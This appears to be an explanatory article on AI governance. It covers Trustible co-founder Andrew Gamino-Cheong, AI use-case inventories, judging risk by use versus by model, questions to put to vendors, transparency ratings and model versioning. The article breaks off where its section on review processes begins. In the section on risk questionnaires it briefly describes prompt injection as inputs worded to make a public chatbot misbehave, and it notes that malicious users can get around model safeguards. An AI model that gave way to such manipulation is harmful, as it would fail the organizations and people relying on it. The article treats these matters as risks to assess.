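# Andrew Gamino-Cheong on AI use-case inventories and risk assessment in organizations

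## Who Andrew Gamino-Cheong is and what an AI inventory records

Andrew Gamino-Cheong is a machine learning engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Trustible, a company in Arlington, Virginia, that sells software for AI governance. AI governance is the rules, reviews and records by which an organization decides what AI to use and on what terms. Gamino-Cheong and Trustible promote an approach that begins with what practitioners call an AI inventory. The organization lists each purpose for which it uses AI, along with the models and outside companies involved, and adds its judgments about risk to the entries.

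### Career and company

Before Trustible, Gamino-Cheong spent seven and a half years at FiscalNote, which sells information and analysis on public policy. According to his BBB National Programs biography, *Andrew Gamino-Cheong*, he worked there as a software engineer, technical lead and engineering director, and helped build the company's search infrastructure and a shared machine learning platform. His Qwoted profile for journalists seeking experts to quote, also titled *Andrew Gamino-Cheong*, adds that he developed AI systems to analyze how governments make policy. He is also a non-resident affiliate of Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute.

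Gerald Kierce, Trustible's other co-founder and its chief executive, also came from FiscalNote. When the company launched publicly in April 2023, it said the pair had spent nearly a decade applying AI to policy and would now apply policy to AI (Trustible, 2023). It had raised $1.6 million, some of it from FiscalNote's founders. Two years later, *Startup Trustible Raises $4.6 Million to Lead in AI Governance* (Bedford, 2025) reported that larger round and a plan to double the Arlington staff.

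Kierce describes the customers as mainly organizations in regulated fields such as healthcare, insurance and financial services. Trustible also markets the software to public agencies. Its users are governance staff more than data scientists, according to Gartner's product listing, *Trustible Responsible AI Governance*. Customers pay an annual subscription in one of two tiers. Both allow unlimited use cases, models and vendors, so Trustible earns nothing extra from a longer inventory. But its founders do profit when an organization decides that it needs an inventory and software to maintain it.

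### Who said what

The best source for separating Gamino-Cheong's own views from Kierce's, and both from company copy, is *Member Spotlight* (2026), which attributes each answer to a speaker. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include large US health systems, published this interview with the two founders in March 2026. Kierce answered all six questions and Gamino-Cheong answered three. The line most likely to be misattributed to Gamino-Cheong, that risk "often depends more on the use case than the model", is Kierce's.

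Gamino-Cheong said little about inventories. He told CHAI that Trustible's software helps organizations "build an inventory of AI systems", suggests potential risks for different use cases, and keeps those assessments current as research, regulatory guidance and reports of AI incidents come in. He said the aim was to alert teams to risks they do not yet know about.

The company's newsletter is harder to attribute. Reletter's directory entry, *The Trustible AI Newsletter*, lists Gamino-Cheong among the authors, along with Tanner Bokor and John Hopkins-Gillispie. But the first issue, from January 2024, is signed by the Trustible team, and Trustible put only the company's name on the twelve issues it sent in the first half of 2025. Gamino-Cheong may well have written a good part of them, since he is the technical founder and much of the content is technical. Nobody outside the company can tell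 which part, so the arguments are best credited to Trustible.

His talks add little. Pansing (2023), in *Interview with Andrew Gamino-Cheong, CTO of Trustible*, spent most of an August 2023 podcast episode going through a Trustible white paper on the risks of generative AI, and the episode's notes do not mention inventories. In September 2025 Gamino-Cheong joined a Trustible-sponsored panel at a conference of the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. The panel discussed intake, the step at which someone proposes a use of AI and the organization records and reviews it. The unsigned description, IAPP's *What is the “Perfect” AI Use Case Intake Process?* (2025), presents intake as the foundation of any inventory an organization can hope to maintain. At the IAPP's 2026 summit he spoke on a panel about governance triggers, which are events that should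 set off a defined review or action. Casovan (2026), in *AI governance has officially been woven into the IAPP Global Summit*, lists the triggers the panel covered, including new data sources and shifts in model performance, but the only detail about Gamino-Cheong's part is that he "shared some best practices".

### Use cases, models and vendors

An AI use case is a specific purpose for which an organization uses AI, along with its users, its data and the people it affects. A model is the trained system that produces the outputs, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. A vendor is an outside company that supplies a model or a product containing one. In everyday talk, people refer to all of these together as "our AI tool", but an inventory has to record them separately.

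Trustible's *AI models, committees, reliance, and safety*, a newsletter issue from February 2025, argues that software companies do not strictly need to supply the model behind their AI features. A large organization could run its own model in the cloud and connect it to the various programs it already buys. Many tools would then use the same model, and the software vendor's name would not show which model handles the data.

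A single use can also need several models. Language models sometimes produce false or invented statements, called hallucinations. One remedy in Trustible's *Understanding the Risks of AI Hallucinations in Medicine* is to have a second model look for errors in the first one's output. A hospital that does this has two models to record for one use.

An invented hospital shows how the records link.

| Use case | Models behind it | Who supplies the product |
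|---|---|---|
| Summarizing internal staff meetings | Speech model A, language model B | Vendor X |
| Drafting notes from conversations between doctors and patients | Speech model A, language model B, checking model C | Vendor Y |
| Answering staff questions about leave | Language model B | The hospital's own IT team |

If the hospital keeps one record for language model B and links all three use cases to it, staff can follow those links when B's developer releases a new version. They will find three uses to consider, only one of which involves patients. If vendor Y changes its terms, they have one use to check. A spreadsheet with one row per product works badly for this because B's details appear in three rows. Someone updates two of them, and after a few months the rows no longer match.

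Trustible describes its inventory as one of "use cases, models, and vendors" and as a system of record, meaning the record to rely on when other documents conflict. The company's entry in a public OECD catalogue, *Trustible AI Governance Platform*, puts use cases first and describes software that identifies risks for each one. The OECD hosts the catalogue but does not vet its contents. Gartner's *AI Governance Platforms* defines an inventory in much the same way, as a central registry of use cases and AI services, including ordinary business software with built-in AI, in which one service may support several uses.

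Competitors do not all choose the same basic unit. Holistic AI's *What is the AI Inventory*, a guide to a rival product, uses an "Asset", which stands for a complete AI system. A general-purpose chatbot that employees use for thirty different things could therefore be a single entry, while an inventory of use cases might need thirty. The shorter list is easier to finish, but the longer one can capture differences like the one Kierce describes between recording an internal call and recording a patient talking to a doctor. Gamino-Cheong's own sentence combines the two units, with an inventory of "AI systems" and risks by "use cases". This is only a phrase from an interview, though, and Trustible's written material is clearer on the point.

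### What a use-case record needs

Trustible's public descriptions list some of what a good record contains, and the rest comes from other organizations' checklists. AI Council Toolkit's *AI Inventory*, an anonymous online guide, gives a sensible minimum that includes an identifier, a plain-language description, an owner, a status and a risk tier. Its companion page, *Use Case Registration*, adds the intended users and whether the organization built or bought the system. SmartSuite, another software company, asks for the data involved, the people who could be affected and the monitoring plan. The table combines these items with Trustible's.

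| Field | What to write in it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, name, description | What the system does, in words an outsider would follow | General practice: AI Council Toolkit |
| Purpose | The problem the use is meant to solve | General practice: AI Council Toolkit |
| Expected benefit | What the organization hopes to gain, to weigh against the risks | Trustible: Kierce's advice to CHAI |
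| Owner | A business unit and a named person | Both: Gartner on Trustible's product, AI Council Toolkit |
| Internal or commercial | Whether the use serves the organization itself or its customers | Trustible: OECD catalogue |
| Users | Who operates the system or reads its output | General practice: AI Council Toolkit |
| People affected | Everyone the output has consequences for | General practice: SmartSuite |
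| Data | What goes in, and from where | General practice: Gartner, SmartSuite |
| Models | Links to model records, with the version in use | Trustible for the link; Gartner for version history |
| Vendors | Links to vendor records | Trustible: Trustible |
| Risks and mitigations | What could go wrong, and the measures that make it less likely or less harmful | Trustible: OECD catalogue |
| Human oversight | Who can check or override the output | Trustible: Trustible |
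| Status | Planned, in development, on trial, live or retired | General practice: AI Council Toolkit |
| Decision | Approved, approved with conditions, rejected or escalated, and on what evidence | Both: Gartner on Trustible's product, SmartSuite |
| Monitoring | What staff will watch once the system is live | Both: Trustible, SmartSuite |

An AI inventory should list the people a system affects separately from its users. When a company uses AI to screen job applications, the users are recruiters, but the people with the most at stake are applicants, who never use the system and may not know it exists.

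The purpose field also has to be specific. Qwoted quotes Gamino-Cheong as saying that AI should never make decisions about firing or disciplining employees. That rule restricts how AI is used, whatever the model, so a company could not apply it from an entry that read "HR assistant, language model, approved". The entry would also have to include what the assistant decides and who makes the final decision.

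Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that most governance teams already have protections in place, particularly for privacy and security, but fail to recognize them as formal mitigations. So the mitigations field should cover what the organization already does, such as access controls or an existing security review, as well as any new protections the AI requires.

Facts about a model or vendor belong in its own record, where staff enter them once. That record could hold the answers to the vendor questions in Trustible's first newsletter: the type of model, the source of its training data, its known limitations, and whether the vendor will train on what customers type in.

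Fifteen fields are a lot to fill in for someone who wants to try a transcription tool. According to the IAPP session description, asking too many questions at the start produces poor answers and leads some teams to skip the process, while asking too few leaves reviewers without the context they need. The solution proposed there is to divide the questions among business, technical and governance teams, which seems right. A department head can explain the purpose and name the people affected, but will rarely know which version of a model is running and probably should not assign the risk tier.

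### Why organizations keep inventories

An organization cannot review AI it does not know it has. OneTrust's *AI Discovery and Registry*, a page from another competitor, lists what a proposal form tends to miss: AI features in software the company subscribes to, internally built agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), model changes, and "shadow AI" that employees adopt outside the standard review.

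Kierce told CHAI that an organization may have hundreds or thousands of use cases, and that a hospital system might have only a handful of people to review them. With a thousand use cases and five reviewers, each reviewer would have two hundred, which at one a day would take most of a working year. Someone has to decide which to review first, and to do that they need a list that shows at least roughly how risky each use case is.

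Trustible observed in its first newsletter that customers and regulators were also increasingly asking where organizations use AI, including in their supply chains. Two standards give organizations another reason to collect this information. The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends having a mechanism for inventorying AI systems. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and auditors can certify organizations against it. Legaltech Hub, a directory of legal software, lists mapping to both standards as a function of Trustible's product.

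Holistic AI goes further, stating that ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act require organizations to keep a clear record of their AI systems. This is imprecise for the AI Act, because its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which many everyday uses are not. The weaker claim that a company cannot work out which of its uses the law covers until it has listed them is easier to defend.

Gamino-Cheong wants an inventory to be more than a list drawn up once for an audit. He told CHAI that many organizations have built intake processes, but that governance also has to continue for the rest of a system's life. An organization that deployed AI a year ago may now need to replace or reassess its models, often with little information about what changed between versions. If its inventory records a model's name but not its version, staff may not notice that there is anything to reassess.

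## Why risk is judged by the use and not only by the model

### Three levels of governance

Best of AI's *AI Governance Is Not Just About The Models* (2023) is a short summary of an article that divided AI governance into the levels of organization, use case and model. The article was probably Trustible's, because the company restated the division in its March 2025 newsletter and said it had already discussed these layers on its blog. The summary names no author, and nothing connects the article to Gamino-Cheong in particular.

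| Level | What it covers | Who is responsible | What goes on file | A typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Policies on ethics, accountability and safety, and whether people follow them | Senior leaders and legal teams | Internal policies | Teaching new staff their governance duties |
| Use case | Whether one application of AI meets the organization's standards | The owner of the use, with reviewers | The goals, justification and risks of using AI for the task | Assessing the risks of a proposed use |
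| Model | Fairness, accuracy, security and privacy | AI and machine learning teams | Evaluation results | Evaluating a model |

The tasks come from Trustible, and most of the rest comes from the summary. The summary doesn't specify who is responsible for the use-case level, but the owner named in the inventory is the obvious choice, since that person knows why the organization wants the tool. The article argued that machine learning teams should not have to do all of this alone.

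Layered schemes existed before 2023. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) proposed an "hourglass" of connected governance layers for organizations. But some schemes have no separate level for uses. IBM's *Trust in AI requires human accountability* splits the work into organizational governance and model governance, and puts the question of "what your risks are" under models. A company that followed this literally could approve a model once and treat every later use as approved.

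### The argument from use

Kierce told CHAI that risk often depends more on the use than the model, in response to the common idea that governance is mostly about models. Until recently the distinction hardly mattered. A bank's model for predicting whether borrowers would repay their loans could do nothing else, so checking the model more or less meant checking the use. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) argue that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, changed this. One model can now serve many purposes, and an evaluation of the model cannot cover them all.

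Their example is a model that occasionally produces a false summary. Someone who uses it on a film review has little to lose, while someone who uses it on a legal contract may lose a lot, even though the model errs at the same rate in both cases. An error does harm only if someone relies on it without noticing and something important depends on it. Both conditions depend on the setting, so a model's test scores can't show whether they hold. Terren (2025) makes a similar point about institutions in *Beyond Safe Models*, arguing that a well-behaved model can still cause harm where oversight is weak or incentives conflict.

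The use can also change a model's error rate. According to Trustible's newsletter on medical hallucinations, general-purpose language models lack specialized medical knowledge, and doctors' notes are full of jargon and inconsistencies. A model has to learn that one drug may have several names, but that "edema" is too general to replace "leg swelling". A score from tests on everyday text is therefore a poor guide to performance in a clinic.

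The use also determines what the AI should be compared with. Kierce said that in some cases AI may add less risk than the human alternative. A tired doctor writing up notes from memory also makes mistakes, and a hospital can only compare the AI with the doctor for a particular task.

### One recording tool, two records

Kierce did not explain how recording a staff call differs from recording a patient's consultation. A hospital working out the difference might start with one record for the speech model, listing its version, measured error rate, supported languages and any accents it handles poorly. Two use-case records would link to it, one for staff calls and one for patient consultations.

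| | Internal staff call | Patient's consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Work matters, some of them confidential | Symptoms, diagnoses, medication, and anything else the patient mentions |
| People affected | The staff on the call and anyone they discuss | The patient, relatives who come up in conversation, and clinicians who later rely on the notes |
| Likely harms | A wrong deadline, or a careless remark kept on file | A missing allergy or wrong dose in the medical record, a leak of health information, or a patient who holds something back because of the recorder |
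| Mitigations | Notice at the start of the call, early deletion, and a chance for participants to correct the summary | Consent with a real option to refuse, a clinician's check before the notes enter the record, restricted access, and regular comparison of notes with recordings |

Suppose the model gets one sentence in two hundred wrong, and each conversation has four hundred sentences. Each transcript will then contain two errors on average. In the staff call, an error might send somebody to the wrong meeting room. In the consultation, "I can't take penicillin" might become "I can take penicillin", and another doctor might prescribe the drug months later.

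The consultation record can go out of date even if the model and the purpose stay the same. Kierce observed that the innovation team at a large hospital usually knows how to supervise an AI system, while the wider staff who get the tool later may not. Having a clinician check the notes is a strong mitigation during a trial with six enthusiasts, but a much weaker one when the clinician has never seen the tool's typical mistakes and has a full waiting room. The hospital should reassess the use when the users change, and offer them training before relying on their checks.

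Separate inventory records take time to create, and an organization could keep splitting uses indefinitely, since even recording a cardiology consultation differs a little from recording a dermatology one. A workable rule is to split a use case when the answer in one of the table's four rows changes enough to alter the decision or the mitigations. Cardiology and dermatology could probably share an inventory record, but psychotherapy could not, because the data is far more sensitive and a leak would do far more harm.

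### From a described use to a list of risks

Piorkowski and colleagues also designed a method for listing possible risks from a description of a use. They call a broad domain such as hiring a "use case", and a specific problem within it, such as analyzing videos of job interviews, a "use". Trustible would call the interview analysis a use case. They also consider the context, the training data, the model and the prompt, which is the input that steers the model. Each of these six elements can bring its own risks.

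The researchers started from an existing catalogue, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, and picked five risks:

- hallucination
- toxic output
- prompt injection, in which someone words an input so as to make the model misbehave
- restrictions on how the model's owner allows people to use it
- personal information in data

The research team then asked a panel of five AI risk researchers, one of them an author of the paper, at what stage of a project someone could spot each risk and under what conditions it deserved attention. The panel produced fourteen conditions, five of them for hallucination. One of those five is that the input includes content created by people, which may contain instructions that lead the model to produce falsehoods. The team turned the conditions into questions and sorted these into three questionnaires. The person proposing the use answers the first. Data scientists answer the other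 two, one when the organization acquires a model and one when it applies the model to the use.

Their worked example is a question-answering chatbot for a tourist attraction's visitor center. The project owner reports that members of the public will type in questions and see the answers. This is enough to flag prompt injection, because some visitors may be malicious. The risk of toxic output depends on whether the developer screened the training data. If the data scientist finds nothing about screening in the model's documentation or in public test results, the researchers would still flag the risk, although they leave the final policy to the organization. The last question is whether the model's terms permit the use. Human reviewers then decide which flagged risks matter for this chatbot.

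The paper's only test of the method is this imagined case, which covers three of the five risks. The paper offers no evidence that project owners answer the questionnaires accurately, or that the questionnaires catch risks an experienced reviewer would miss.

Piorkowski and colleagues hold that the use is the primary determinant of risk, but their questionnaires produce only candidate risks. Deciding which of these are relevant, and how urgent they are, is outside the paper's scope. Answering two of the three questionnaires also takes someone who can interpret model documentation. The paper does support keeping linked records for uses and models, because an organization can then reuse what it knows about a model when a new use comes along. Its case for putting the use first rests on persuasive examples, such as the film review and the contract, rather than on measurements. The researchers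 are independent of Trustible, but their employer also sells AI governance software.

### The case for acting on the model

A use-case assessment begins when someone describes a use. People who want a model's help with a cyberattack or with making fake nude images of a classmate will not describe their plans on an intake form. If anyone can prevent these uses, it is the model's developer, who decides what goes into the training data, what the model refuses to do and who gets access to it.

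An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sets out this position and the replies to it. Supporters of model-centred governance argue that action at training and release can reduce later misuse. Some add that certain outputs are harmful in themselves, so the developer can deal with them most efficiently. The essay's main example is sexual images of real people made without their consent. The harm begins when the model produces the image, whatever the user planned to do with it, and a safeguard added by the developer covers every product that relies on the model.

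Governments have acted on similar reasoning. The US and UK AI institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release for hacking ability and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, among other things. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of respondents agreed with having third parties audit models before deployment, depending on the type of risk. The survey measures what experts expect to work, which is weaker evidence than a record of harms prevented.

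Critics reply that a malicious user can often get around a model's safeguards or switch to a model without them. Long conversations can also make a model's safety training less effective. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues add that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want societies to put more effort into reducing harm from capabilities that will spread anyway.

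The Knight essay calls much of this criticism compelling but still describes model evaluations as necessary. It cites research in which filtering the training data of openly downloadable models was highly effective against some categories of harm. The critics are right that safeguards can fail, but a hospital or a bank has no way to stop strangers from misusing the model it uses. The developer's safeguards, though imperfect, are still more useful against that danger than even a perfect use-case record at the hospital.

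The essay's advice to deployers matches Trustible's approach. It recommends that they assess the specific uses they are responsible for and work backwards from the harms, without trying to cover every risk AI might pose. It also praises US federal guidance, issued under President Biden and reissued under President Trump, that directs agencies to assess each AI use case as a combination of people, procedures and technology.

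But the essay gives two warnings to anyone who keeps such records. First, an organization that assesses its own uses also decides which risks count and how much remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital can list patients under "people affected" without consulting any of them. The essay recommends involving outside experts and representatives of the people who could be harmed. Second, people do not keep to the described use. Carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even where the contract forbids it. Similarly, the record for a leave-policy chatbot should allow for employees who ask it about a medical condition.

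### How the EU AI Act does both

The European Union's AI Act assigns some duties by use and others by model. It bans certain uses and classifies others, including some in education and law enforcement, as high-risk, with requirements for whoever supplies or deploys the system. This classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A language model that a university uses to write its newsletter would become high-risk if the university used it to decide whom to admit.

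Separate articles of the Act place duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risks". These duties apply whether the university uses the model to write newsletters or to choose students. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines the duty to report serious incidents, which include someone copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of a secure environment. The university would have no way of detecting such a theft, even by assessing its admissions process.

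The article that Best of AI summarized predicted that new regulation would focus on organizations and use cases, because model-level requirements are hard to define and may hamper innovation. The high-risk rules fit this prediction, but the duties on general-purpose models do not. The two sets of duties also have different starting dates. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a deployer should check the current timetable rather than rely on the one in the 2024 text.

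### What a deploying organization can judge

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) advises policymakers to identify the harm as precisely as they can, and then the actor best placed to prevent it. The same method works for dividing risks between a deployer and a developer.

The deployer is best placed to judge whatever depends on its setting: what data goes in, who relies on the output, what happens to them if it is wrong, and whether anyone has the time and knowledge to catch the mistake. It can also test the model on its own data. A hospital that compares two hundred sets of notes with the recordings will learn more about its error rate than from any published benchmark.

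Assessing some risks requires information about both the model and its use. For prompt injection, the risk depends on how easily the model is fooled and on who can type into it. A hospital may accept a weakness in a tool for twenty trusted employees but reject the same model for a public website because of it.

A deployer cannot see what was in the training data or how well the developer protects the model's weights. It also cannot control what outsiders do with the same model, or add up the effects of thousands of other deployments on jobs and communities. Piorkowski and colleagues left those wider effects out of their method because such effects do not belong to any one part of a system. A hospital can decide whether to use a model whose developer handles these matters badly, but only if the developer discloses enough for the hospital to judge.

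## What organizations need to know about models and vendors

A hospital can work out from a use-case record how much harm a wrong sentence in a patient's notes would do. To work out how often the speech model will produce one, and for which patients, it needs facts about the model that another company usually holds.

The speech model in the earlier example averaged two errors per conversation. That average could mean about twenty errors per conversation for the 5% of patients whose accent was rare in the training data, and about one for everyone else. A hospital that saw only the average might approve the tool for all patients. If it saw the figures for each group, it would probably restrict the tool, even though the use is the same.

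### Questions to put to a vendor

Trustible's first newsletter, in January 2024, listed seven questions for buyers to ask AI vendors. Gamino-Cheong's article *Choosing the Best AI Tools* (2024) gives many of the reasons for asking them. The table pairs the questions with what a buyer would learn from a good answer. The entries on explainability and customers' inputs are inferences, and the others mostly follow his article.

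| Question | What the answer should reveal |
|---|---|
| What type of model is it, and is it explainable? | Whether staff could give a rejected job applicant a reason for the model's output |
| Where does the training data come from? | Whether the data covers the people and specialist subjects involved, and whether its collection raises legal or ethical problems |
| Will the vendor train on what customers put in? | Whether patient details or trade secrets could end up in a model that other customers use |
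| What are the system's known limitations? | Which tasks to keep away from it, and whether the vendor has looked for weaknesses at all |
| What are the vendor's AI policies? | Whether anyone there reviews performance regularly and handles reports of incidents |
| How does the vendor document its systems? | Whether the buyer can check the sales team's answers against anything |
| What has the vendor done about bias and fairness? | Which groups the vendor tested for, and which the buyer will have to test for itself |

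Gamino-Cheong recommends asking for two documents, a datasheet and a model card. A datasheet describes how the developer collected and cleaned a dataset, whom it covers and how good it is. A model card describes the model's design, training and test results, and the best ones also list its risks and who is responsible for managing them once other companies deploy it. Gamino-Cheong thinks vendors may reasonably keep details of a model's architecture secret, but calls a refusal to share test results a "massive red flag".

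Gamino-Cheong criticizes "scoreboarding", the habit of choosing a model by its benchmark scores alone, because the scores leave out legal problems with the training data and any decline in performance over time. The article also warns that a bigger dataset can bring bigger copyright and privacy risks, and it tells buyers to examine the software around the model, including whether it can retrieve the organization's data or act on a user's behalf. A chatbot that can change an employee's leave record can do more damage than one that only explains the leave policy, even if both use the same model. Gamino-Cheong, the chief technology officer, therefore wants buyers to review each product in the context of its intended use, a position close to Kierce's.

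Like Trustible's questions, a US government list, the IPR Center's *Sample Questions for Potential Artificial Intelligence Partners and Vendors*, begins with the source of the training data. The next questions are how the vendor identifies and documents its sources. These follow-ups are useful because a vendor can say "publicly available data" without having kept a record of what it collected.

### What Trustible's model ratings measure

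Many vendors did not build the model inside their product. A company that sells a note-taking tool may have bought access to a language model from OpenAI or Google, so it may not know what the training data contained. The buyer then depends on whatever the model's developer has published.

For its first Model Transparency Ratings, in April 2024, Trustible graded the public documentation of 21 language models or families of related models. Its staff read only what the developers themselves had published, such as technical papers, press releases and pages on code-sharing sites. They assessed this material against 30 criteria, derived mainly from the EU AI Act's disclosure rules for general-purpose models. Some criteria needed only a yes or no, such as whether the developer had posted an acceptable use policy. Others, such as the sources of training data, had four levels: unknown, low, medium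 and high. These levels reflected whether a deployer would know enough to judge if the model suited a task. The overall rating depended on how many criteria earned a yes or at least a "medium".

Version 2 followed in April 2025 and covered 39 language models. Trustible revised the criteria for training data and applied the evaluation criteria to all models instead of only the most powerful. It also added separate grades for the AI Act and for a proposed California law on training data. Trustible's *How Will the Next Economic Downturn Impact AI Adoption?*, the newsletter issue that announced the results, put xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3 at the bottom with 25% overall and the OLMo models at the top with 80%. OLMo's developer publishes its training data in full. Nearly a quarter of the models scored 10% or less for transparency about data. These scores describe what developers had published by early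 2025, so they are a poor guide to the models on sale now.

A high rating means that a developer has disclosed a lot, not that its model is safe. A developer that trained a model carelessly and described the process in full would outscore a careful developer that published nothing. In a milder example from the 2024 ratings, OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4's design or data but published an extensive account of its safety testing. Sima (2025), introducing a different scorecard in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, writes that security leaders want to know whether they can trust a model. A disclosure rating cannot answer that question, but it does show how much a buyer would have to find out for itself.

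Trustible acknowledged that some of its grading was subjective and that developers might tell customers more in confidence, though it found no public procedure for requesting that information. A large bank offering a big contract may therefore learn more than the ratings suggest, but a small clinic probably will not.

The best independent comparison is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), in which university researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The index covers fewer models than Trustible's ratings, only one flagship model per company, but it has more criteria, not all of which matter to a buyer. According to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues' *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), an early edition scored developers on whether they disclosed the wages they paid for data labor. That disclosure would rarely decide whether a hospital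 buys a transcription tool.

Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their models to the Stanford researchers, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. They put all the reports online, and a governance team could use facts from them in its own model records.

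Both projects recorded falling transparency scores. Trustible noticed in April 2025 that scores had fallen from one generation of models to the next, whereas a separate Stanford report had found transparency rising between 2023 and 2024. Companies then scored worse in the December 2025 index, though this may be partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies they had not scored before. Still, neither project gives buyers much reason to expect developers to volunteer more information.

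### When a model changes but its name does not

Even good documentation goes out of date when the developer changes the model. In spring 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-4o new image-generation abilities, and users posted huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Trustible asked why OpenAI still called the model GPT-4o. A company might have approved it for writing text. Its staff could now make images that infringed someone's copyright, but the company couldn't tell from the name that the model needed another review.

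Trustible proposed that AI developers adopt semantic versioning, a numbering system common in other software. A version number such as 2.4.1 has three parts. Developers raise the last part when they fix a bug, the middle part when they add a feature that leaves existing ones working, and the first part when they make a change that may stop other programs from working with theirs. A customer can then install small fixes automatically and test anything more serious first. Microsoft's cloud service instead labeled versions of GPT-4o by release date, with only a few brief notes on the differences between them.

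GPT-4o is an awkward example for this proposal because semantic versioning shows whether customers' software will still work, while Trustible was worried about legal risk. Image generation was an added feature, so OpenAI would have raised only the middle version number if existing text requests still worked. A company that reviewed only breaking changes would then have accepted the update without checking its copyright risk.

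A model's behavior can also change while its interface, the format in which programs send it requests and receive answers, stays the same. Suppose a new version writes shorter summaries. Every program that uses it still runs, and people who read summaries of staff meetings prefer the shorter ones. But the shorter summary of a patient's notes leaves out that the patient stopped taking a drug last month. Whether this is a breaking change depends on what the customer uses the model for, which the developer seldom knows. Developers of ordinary software can write down what each function should return and check every release against that list, but nobody can write such a list for every document a language model might summarize.

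A product's behavior can change even if the model does not, for example because the vendor rewrites its standing instructions to the model or adds a filter. A version number for the model alone would not reveal such a change. In 2024 Trustible noted that components like these might sit between users and the largest models, and found no discussion of them in any developer's documentation.

Semantic versioning would still be better than a name that never changes, because customers would at least know that something had changed. Microsoft's dates already show that much, but they don't show what changed, and three numbers would add only a little. A deployer would learn more from results for the old and new versions on the same tests, and would benefit more from being able to stay on the old version until it had studied those results.

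Gamino-Cheong told CHAI in March 2026 that organizations have to assess new versions of a model themselves if they don't have a good account of the changes. A hospital could keep two hundred recorded consultations along with notes that clinicians have corrected, run the old and new versions on the recordings, and compare the mistakes. It should look at the kinds of mistake as well as the total, since a version with fewer errors overall might make more errors about doses.

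Such a test can more easily show that an update is unsafe than that it is safe. If the new version makes no dangerous errors in two hundred consultations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. (At 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.) In a hospital that records a hundred consultations a day, that would be one or two dangerous errors daily. Clinicians would still need to check the notes after the update passed.

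### Bringing your own model

An organization would have more control over changes if it ran the model itself. This is one attraction of "bring your own model", an arrangement Trustible described in February 2025, in which a large organization connects its own model to the software it buys.

Trustible's first argument for organizations having their own model was cost. Software companies were charging extra per user for AI features that many users rarely needed. An organization with its own model could instead share computing power among its staff as needed. Because every request would pass through a system the organization controlled, it could also monitor use in one place, protect private data better and set its own limits on what the model does.

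Trustible expected vendors to object, though it quoted none. Some regard their prompts as trade secrets, and a customer that runs the model could read those prompts in its logs. Some have fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, for their product. Some make money by reselling AI. Trustible thought large customers might prevail anyway, as they have when they insisted on running software on their own premises instead of in a vendor's cloud.

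The objection about fine-tuning deserves more weight than Trustible gave it. Trustible argued that performance should not suffer much if the customer's model is the same as the vendor's or very similar. That is probably true for rewriting emails. But a tool for cardiology consultations may get much of its accuracy from further training on cardiology, and a hospital that substitutes a general model would lose that benefit. The hospital would also be using a combination the vendor had never tested, and if the notes were wrong, the hospital and the vendor could each blame the other's part of the system.

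Running a model also does not reveal how its developer trained it. A hospital can download a model and use the same version for years without knowing anything about the training data. The choice of model affects how much it can find out. In Trustible's 2024 ratings, every model with downloadable weights scored at least "medium" for overall transparency, while many proprietary models scored lower. Running a downloaded model suits organizations that have engineers to maintain it, but a flaw in a model shared across their tools would affect all those tools at once.

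### How much buyers know in practice

Some of the best recent evidence comes from British finance. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth survey of the subject. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey.

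Outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems that these firms reported. The share was a third in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 17% in 2022. Among the systems that firms rated as highly material, or most important, the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years. The regulators warned that differences in who responded and what the surveys covered limit such comparisons.

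Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of these systems, and 81% relied mainly on vendors' own assurances about security, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *Financial Times* coverage. A small hospital or charity may well know less, because regulated financial firms probably have more specialists and more bargaining power than most AI buyers.

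Vendors' secrecy only partly explains why many firms don't claim a deep understanding of AI. DIGIT reported that 34% of respondents cited limited transparency as a constraint on using outside AI. If the same firms answered both questions, at least 42% neither claimed a deep understanding nor cited transparency as a constraint. Some of these firms may never have asked their vendors for more information. While 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had AI policies, principles or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. Firms can do much of both without a vendor's cooperation by checking outputs against their own records.

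Only the developer can supply facts about training data, and a single firm has little leverage over a very large supplier. The survey found that the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, so an insurer that gets a poor answer from one of them has few alternatives. Legal duties to disclose these facts, such as those the AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models, are likely to achieve more than a better questionnaire.

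## How reviews are run and what governance software can and cannot do

Suppose nurses at the invented hospital want an AI assistant to help answer messages patients send through the hospital's website. The assistant would read each message and the patient's record, then draft a reply for a nurse to edit and send. Before anyone uses the assistant, the proposal has to go through intake, a risk assessment and a decision. Staff then have to watch how the assistant performs and reassess it when something changes.

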